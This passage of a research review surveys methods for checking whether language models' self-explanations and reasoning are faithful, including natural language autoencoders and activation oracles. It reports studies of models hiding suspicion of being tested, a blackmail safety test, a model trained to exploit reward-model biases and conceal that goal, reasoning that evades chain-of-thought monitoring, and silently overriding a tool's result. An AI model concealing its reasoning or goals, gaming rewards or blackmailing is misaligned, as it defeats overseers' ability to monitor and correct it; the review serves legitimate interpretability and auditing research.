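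A rate of 6% or 7% may be tolerable for someone who wants a rough idea of how a model treats a type of case, but it is high for a hospital that would act on each explanation separately, particularly as people are more inclined to accept wrong answers that come with fluent explanations. Mayne and colleagues say that such an average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

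### Passing the test without describing the mechanism

This test measures something close to simulatability, and an explanation can do well on it without being faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

Suppose a model explains that it diagnosed heart disease because the patient is over 50 and gets chest pain during exercise. The model might have added up weights, checked a list of conditions, or compared the patient with similar cases from its training data. If all three procedures give the same answers for similar patients, the explanation is equally useful for predicting the model's answers in each case, but an engineer can't learn from it which procedure the model used. As an extreme example, Claude's account of carrying the one would let a child who couldn't add predict Claude's answers perfectly, even though it misdescribes the computation.

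Mayne and colleagues reply in effect that users need explanations in order to predict the model's behavior, and that researchers have long judged LIME and SHAP by similar standards. This is a reasonable standard for a user such as a patient, who may want to know whether a lower blood pressure reading would have changed the result but doesn't care how the model stores the number. An engineer who wants to fix the model does care, as does an investigator who suspects that it will behave differently in untested circumstances.

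The paper partly addresses this concern by testing whether a model's own explanation is better than an outsider's. The researchers took only the top three models from each family and replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. They then repeated the predictions.

| Family | Gain with the model's own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
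|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the model's own explanations were better. Part of the advantage could come from a model's access to its own chain of thought, but the Gemma models, which don't reason at length before answering, had an advantage too. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

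The advantage is consistent but small. In every family, explanations from other models produced at least 88% of the gain, even though those models were explaining their own answers and had no information about the model whose answers the predictor had to predict. Most of what the predictors learned must therefore have been things that any capable model would have written, such as which symptoms usually matter for heart disease. The remaining gain suggests that models can report something about their own tendencies, but this might be only a general account of what they give weight to, which would be far less than observing a computation.

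The positive result also doesn't contradict the hint experiments, because its related questions varied the patient's age or cholesterol but never added or removed a professor's opinion. A model could describe its use of medical features well enough to score highly and still leave out every hint. The same test would detect the omission if the related questions included versions without the hint, since a predictor given an explanation that didn't mention the hint would expect the model's answer to stay the same.

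Another limit is that nearly all the evidence comes from tables of features and questions with two possible answers. The researchers regard extending the method to free text as an open problem. Better predictors might get more out of the explanations or need them less. The models also had no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons, and nobody yet knows how well the results carry over to models that have one.

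### Training models to explain themselves

If a model's explanations are only partly faithful, a developer might try to improve them by training, but nobody has a set of correct explanations to train on. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, made approximate explanations from the model's own behaviour.

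They tested Tulu-2, a pair of models built on Llama 2, on three classification tasks, one of which was deciding whether a short message was positive or negative. For each message, they covered up one word at a time and recorded how far the probability of the model's original answer fell. They treated the word that caused the largest fall as the most important. In "I hate waking up early", that word might be "hate".

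The researchers used this word to build explanations in three styles. An attribution names the word, a redaction repeats the sentence with the word blanked out, and a counterfactual replaces the word so that the answer should change, as in "I love waking up early". In all three styles, the model answers before it explains, so none of them is a chain of thought. They trained the models on 50,000 of these explanations, mixed with 10,000 examples from the models' original training so that the models wouldn't lose other skills.

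Doi and colleagues tested each explanation by editing the message as the explanation implied and giving the edited message to the model in a separate session. They counted the explanation as faithful if the model's answer changed. The table shows the share of explanations that passed for the larger model on positive and negative messages, and the share of constructed explanations that passed, which the researchers measured on a sample of the training data.

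| Style | Before training | After training | Constructed explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 14.0% | 25.5% | 30.4% |
| Redaction | 11.0% | 20.4% | 30.4% |
| Counterfactual | 30.3% | 59.5% | 43.5% |

Training models on the correct answers without explanations usually improved the scores little or made them worse, so most of the gain came from the explanations. There were exceptions, such as a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where the faithfulness of the larger model's counterfactuals fell from 24.3% to 19.2%.

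Most attributions failed the test even after training, partly because an explanation can correctly name the most influential word and still count as unfaithful. As the last column shows, blanking out that word changed the answer in only 30.4% of cases, because a message with several negative words stays negative without one of them.

The researchers identified important words by covering them up, and tested the explanations in nearly the same way. A model could therefore improve by learning which kinds of word usually sway an answer, such as "hate" or "boring", without any access to its own processing. The training did carry over to other forms of explanation, which makes it less likely that the models had merely memorised a format. Models that had learned to name a single word also did better when they could name several, with the larger model's score rising from 23.4% to 43.5%. Training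 in one style improved the others too, so a model that had learned to name the important word became better at rewriting the sentence to reverse its answer.

That is useful to someone who wants to know which words to change, and Mayne and colleagues measure the same kind of knowledge. They suggest that developers could use the score from their measurements as a training target. If developers did, a high score would be weaker evidence of faithfulness, much as the ERASER scores became less useful once a model could improve them without giving a real explanation.

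### Reasoning in the models of 2026

Developers also read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, and they call a model's reasoning monitorable if it reveals what they are looking for. Reasoning can be monitorable without being complete. If a model intends to delete a file that its user wanted to keep, one sentence about the plan is enough for a developer to step in, even if the chain leaves out what led to the plan.

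How a company trains its models can affect whether their chain of thought is a faithful explanation. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought to the training signal in around 8% of training episodes. If rewards depend on how the reasoning looks, training can change what a model writes in its reasoning without changing what it does. Redwood Research counts this as at least the second independent incident of its kind at Anthropic, and argues that it significantly lowers confidence that the model's reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave.

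Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling the contents of its extended thinking, Anthropic's name for the reasoning before an answer. This doesn't establish that the model controls its reasoning in ordinary use, but it does mean that a developer has to rely more on the model's disposition to write its reasoning openly and less on its inability to do otherwise.

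OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor's. Anthropic has reported that Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), solves more problems without writing down its reasoning. These may be different changes, because the first could mean that the written reasoning is less informative, while the second means that more problems are solved with no text to judge. Models can also leave out more than the steps of a calculation. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that, according to Anthropic's study of the model's internals, Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts but didn't write this down.

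A model that needs fewer written steps could still pass the prediction test, since the explanation it gives when asked might help an observer as much as before. But that explanation would describe computation done outside the written steps, so researchers could no longer check it by altering those steps and seeing whether the answer changes.

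## Translating activations into English

When a model solves a problem without writing out its reasoning, researchers have to examine its activations to learn how. Attribution graphs are one way to do this, but each one takes a specialist a lot of work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) presents a method that turns a single activation into a few short paragraphs of English. The aim is an explanation that is as easy to read as a chain of thought but comes from the model's internals rather than from its own account.

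### A round trip through text

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through some restricted form. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the restricted form is English text. The NLA consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study:

- The verbalizer receives an activation h, here the whole list of numbers at one layer for one token, and writes a text about it.
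- The reconstructor receives only the text and produces a new list of numbers, ĥ.

Training reduces the average squared error between the two lists:

L = E[ ‖h − ĥ‖² ]

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the reconstructor gets to h, so nobody has to supply correct explanations.

The formula doesn't require readable text, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. During the main training they also penalised the verbalizer for drifting from that style. To check for a private code, they paraphrased the texts, translated them into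 French and shuffled their points. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers report accuracy as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

Suppose there are only two activations, (4, 0) and (0, 4), each with two numbers instead of the thousands in a real activation. Their mean is (2, 2), and guessing it for either one gives a squared error of 2² + 2² = 8. If the reconstructor produces (3, 1) and (1, 3), each squared error is 1² + 1² = 2, and the FVE is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The NLAs in the paper reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. FVE compares only lists of numbers, so an FVE of 0.75 doesn't mean that three-quarters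 of the sentences are true.

### What researchers found with it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the texts in five settings where they knew something the activation should contain. For three Claude models, the texts became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly, as when the score for Claude Opus 4.6 on one classification task rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original passage would do well on all five tests, so they show that the texts carry information but not that an NLA is the best way to get it.

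One case study concerns an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the NLA's texts kept referring to Russian long before the reply, and before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language, and they later found such data.

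In another case, they rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and used that instead of the tool's result, and an attribution graph supported this.

The researchers also used the method in reverse, editing the text to change the model's activation. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the NLA's text for the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house".

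### Unspoken suspicion and a hidden motive

Anthropic used NLAs while testing Opus 4.6 before its release. In one safety test, the model reads that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, the model did not blackmail him or mention a test, but an NLA text included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

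To measure this more widely, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as suspicious if the text for any of them referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports a rate of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never voiced suspicion during that test. The rate was 26% on a standard set of coding problems and under 1% on ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to the use of their data.

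These figures are useful for comparing tests but do not measure how strongly the model suspects anything. Checking 100 tokens instead of 50 would probably raise them all. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure showed less suspicion than the model's written reasoning, apparently because the 50 tokens mostly missed the part where the model expressed it.

The announcement also reports an auditing game with the model that Marks and colleagues trained to have a hidden goal. The model's training included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in the systems that score AI answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. The model then learned to exploit most of these biases and to conceal this. The auditor, an AI agent, won if it discovered the hidden goal. Without access to the training data, it won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without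 one, even with other interpretability tools.

An auditor who fails at least 85% of the time can't certify a model as safe, but the improvement is large. The improvement depended on the choice of layer, and the researchers knew from earlier work where to look. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the motive connecting them. When the auditor could search only the documents from the first stage of training, which included the invented study, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing.

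The verbalizer had also started as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so its information about the study might have come from its own weights instead of the activation. This hardly matters to an auditor, because the suspect model contains the same information, but it matters more to a researcher who wants to know what a particular activation represents.

### How much of the text is false

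NLA texts often contain confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the texts' claims about the passage that the studied model was reading. They report that the rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about a passage's theme were right more often than claims about its details. For example, when the passage was about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true, so the researchers looked for repeated themes when they read the texts.

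In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (September 2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues found that between 76% and 93% of claims from the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models were unsupported or contradicted by the passage. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three open models by the same recipe, this share rose as the reconstructions improved.

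One study found a flat rate and the other a rising one. Both may be right, since they examined different models and used different judges. The September figures also come from a strict measure, which counts a claim as unsupported unless the passage states or implies it. If a verbalizer correctly reported a plan that the model had formed but not yet written down, the judge might well mark that claim as unsupported.

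Many of the errors are unambiguous, however. One passage gave the singer Jonn Hart's stage name and then his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbalizer's text gave three other names for him, all invented. The text was still right that a real name followed a stage name, so it could have helped the reconstructor.

### Identifying an activation and describing it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that accurate reconstruction cannot show that the texts are true, because the reconstructor only needs text that identifies the activation, and text can do that without correctly describing what the activation does. They compare the verbalizer to a witness whose description lets the police pick a suspect out of a line-up but doesn't establish what the suspect did.

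A false sentence can score well, as a small example shows. Suppose the activation (4, 0) occurs while a model writes a letter refusing a loan, and interventions have shown that raising the first number makes the letter gentler. The table lists three possible texts for this activation, with invented reconstructions.

| Text | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A letter refusing a loan. | (3, 1) | 2 |
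| A letter refusing a loan. The model is choosing gentle words. | (3, 1) | 2 |
| A letter refusing a loan. The model is hiding the bank's real reasons. | (4, 1) | 1 |

The third text is false but has the lowest error. Words like "bank" and "reasons" are common in refusal letters, so they bring the reconstruction closer to the original activation. The true sentence about gentle words does not improve the score. Training would therefore reward the verbalizer for the false accusation, and an auditor who read it might conclude that the model was deceiving customers.

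Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had some evidence that truth matters to the score. Deleting true claims from the texts harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims related to the passage also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that this is expected if the score increases with closeness to the topic, since true claims are usually the closest. The deleted claims were all about the passage, so the experiment didn't test any claim about what the model was doing.

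They acknowledge that Anthropic's researchers never treated reconstruction as proof, and that each case study has support from another method. But they worry that such support is hardest to find where it matters most. Researchers can check for faulty training data, for example, but they have no record to consult on whether a model believes it is being tested.

The researchers checked this indirectly in three ways. They compared tests with real use, made test prompts more realistic, and steered the model towards or away from a pattern of activations linked to being tested. The NLA measure generally moved as they expected. Šekrst and Geld respond that these results show only that something in the model distinguishes tests from real use. It could be a belief about being tested, or a reaction to artificial-looking prompts or to the format of a benchmark.

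They seem right that the evidence doesn't establish a belief. The weaker finding is still a warning, and a developer could follow it up by steering the model and watching its behaviour, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

One of Anthropic's experiments came close to testing a claim about the model's reasons. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but indicated in the prompt that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. When they edited the NLA's text so that even numbers earned a penalty and steered the model with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often. They take this as evidence that the text captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that the model might have responded to the edit as it would to a new instruction. The effect was fragile, and Anthropic's researchers say the original behaviour doesn't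 appear to replicate through the company's public interface.

### Proposed repairs

Lek and colleagues changed the reward. They showed that squared error ignores some useful information, using an example in which activations can point up, down, left or right. A text that narrows the choice to left or right halves the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the reconstructor's best guess is still zero and the verbalizer gets no reward for the added information.

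In a version called Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a copy of the activation with random noise added, and has to use the text to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could be either "up" or "right", the text now determines which one it is. The table gives the share of claims that the passage contradicted or didn't support.

| Studied model | Anthropic's released NLA | NLA retrained by the same recipe | Flow-NLA |
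|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Another model could classify the original passages about as accurately using the Flow-NLA texts as using the retrained NLAs' texts. But with the Flow-NLA texts it was worse at predicting whether two of the three studied models would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. Most claims remained unsupported, and Lek and colleagues say their reward can still favour unsupported wording.

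A more direct fix is to reward the verbalizer for getting facts right. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward*, describes trying this with one open model. About 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in its NLA's texts were false. Replacing them with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the general topics and style lowered it by only 0.072, so the false details evidently contained much of the information. The author then added a reward for names and numbers that appeared in the passage. The share that appeared there rose from 12% to 42%, and the FVE stayed at about 0.41.

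This is a single informal experiment, and a verbalizer can get the new reward by copying names. Checking names against the passage also wouldn't catch the false sentence about the bank's real reasons, because that sentence is a claim about the model.

Šekrst and Geld do address such claims, proposing that NLAs report the part of a text that identifies an activation separately from the part that describes what the activation does. They would treat the second part as a hypothesis until someone has tested it. The test could reuse the method from the couplet. In the loan example, adding the sentence about hidden reasons moves the reconstruction from (3, 1) to (4, 1), a difference of (1, 0). A researcher would add (1, 0) to the model's activation and read the new letter. If the letter is gentler but just as open about the reasons, the sentence has failed the test. They suggest that exploratory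 work could skip this test but an audit should not.

### Asking questions about an activation

An NLA produces whatever text best helps reconstruct the activation, so a researcher can't ask it about a particular concern. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. The researcher writes a prompt with placeholder tokens, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the system scales an activation from the studied model to the size of the oracle's own activation and adds the two. The oracle then answers in words.

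Unlike an NLA, an oracle needs training examples with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and exercises in predicting the words before or after an activation. They then tested the oracles on quite different problems. One used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

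They also trained models on facts about fictional people, gave the models only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", and asked the oracle for the person's favourite food or sport. It was right about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The input text didn't contain the answers, so the oracle couldn't have found them by recovering that text.

Asking an oracle a question is convenient, but its answer may be a guess based on the question. If an auditor asks whether a model represents its user as Russian, "yes" is weaker evidence than an NLA text that mentions Russian unprompted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles and found that rewording a question could change the oracles' scores by about 10%. When asked why a model had responded as it did to a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand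 names.

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrongly and do not express uncertainty. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) looked for a way to tell good answers from bad ones. They tested four oracles on the secret-word game, with 20 possible words and 6,000 trials for each method. A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

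Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 was useless. One oracle answered "100" almost every time, and another gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the most common answer appeared worked much better. In one pair of trials where the secret word was "blue", an oracle gave 100% confidence for both a right and a wrong answer, while repeated questioning gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

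The best method replaced free-text answers with the probability the oracle assigned to each of the 20 candidates. This raised accuracy from 22–43% to 53–65%. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one at least 92% of the time. Oracles evidently detect more than their free-text answers show, because those answers tend to be generic words such as "secret" or "password". But an auditor looking for an unknown motive has no list of candidates to score. Torrielli and colleagues suggest using repeated sampling or the probability of the answer to decide which answers to check first.

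### Training a model to explain its own computation

Šekrst and Geld want descriptions of what a state does, and one way to get them is to train a model on the results of interventions. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer three kinds of question:

- What kind of text makes a given internal feature active?
- How would the output change if an activation were replaced with one from another prompt?
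- How would the answer change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were removed?

Researchers can find the correct answer for the second and third kinds by running the experiment. The third is also relevant to the hints that models leave out of their chains of thought, because the training rewards a model for correctly reporting a hint's effect. Answers to the first kind are less certain because they come from an automated labelling procedure, and a model trained on those labels will also learn the procedure's mistakes.

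Li and colleagues also tested "privileged access", the idea that a model can learn to explain its own internals better than another model can. They trained several models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B. The first column shows how closely the descriptions matched the reference labels, with a maximum score of 100. The second, also out of 100, shows how well descriptions of whole activations, which the models had not seen in training, predicted the text on which those activations were strong.

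| Source of the description | Single features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another family | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The model explained its own activations better than the unrelated model did and, on whole activations, much better than a larger and more capable relative. But Llama-3-8B did just as well, so the advantage seems to come from similar internal representations, which another model can also have. The gap with the larger model may also be partly due to format. Its activations have a different length, so it needed an extra layer to convert those of the smaller model. Training that layer in advance raised the larger model's score on single features from 63.9 to 74.1.

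This is still useful to developers, who usually have a copy of the model they want to explain, or a closely related model. It is weaker support for the idea that models can introspect in the way people believe they can.

### Learning about a model by talking to it

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Been Kim, John Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should try to help its user understand it through conversation. The model adapts its explanations to its picture of what the user knows, and the user gradually comes to understand the model better. Kim and colleagues contrast this approach, which they call agentic interpretability, with "inspective" methods, which examine the model's internals. They especially hope that people could learn concepts that a model has and humans lack, which a researcher who labels features might not recognise.

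They acknowledge that the method may be less complete in exchange for being interactive. It also relies on a cooperative model, so they consider it less suitable for high-stakes safety work where the model may be deceptive. The method is also hard to evaluate because the user's replies are part of the process. Two people who talk to the same model will have different conversations, and one may learn more because she asks better questions.

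A cooperative model can also describe itself incorrectly, as Claude did when explaining how it adds. Finding such a mistake would require comparing the model's explanation with its activations.
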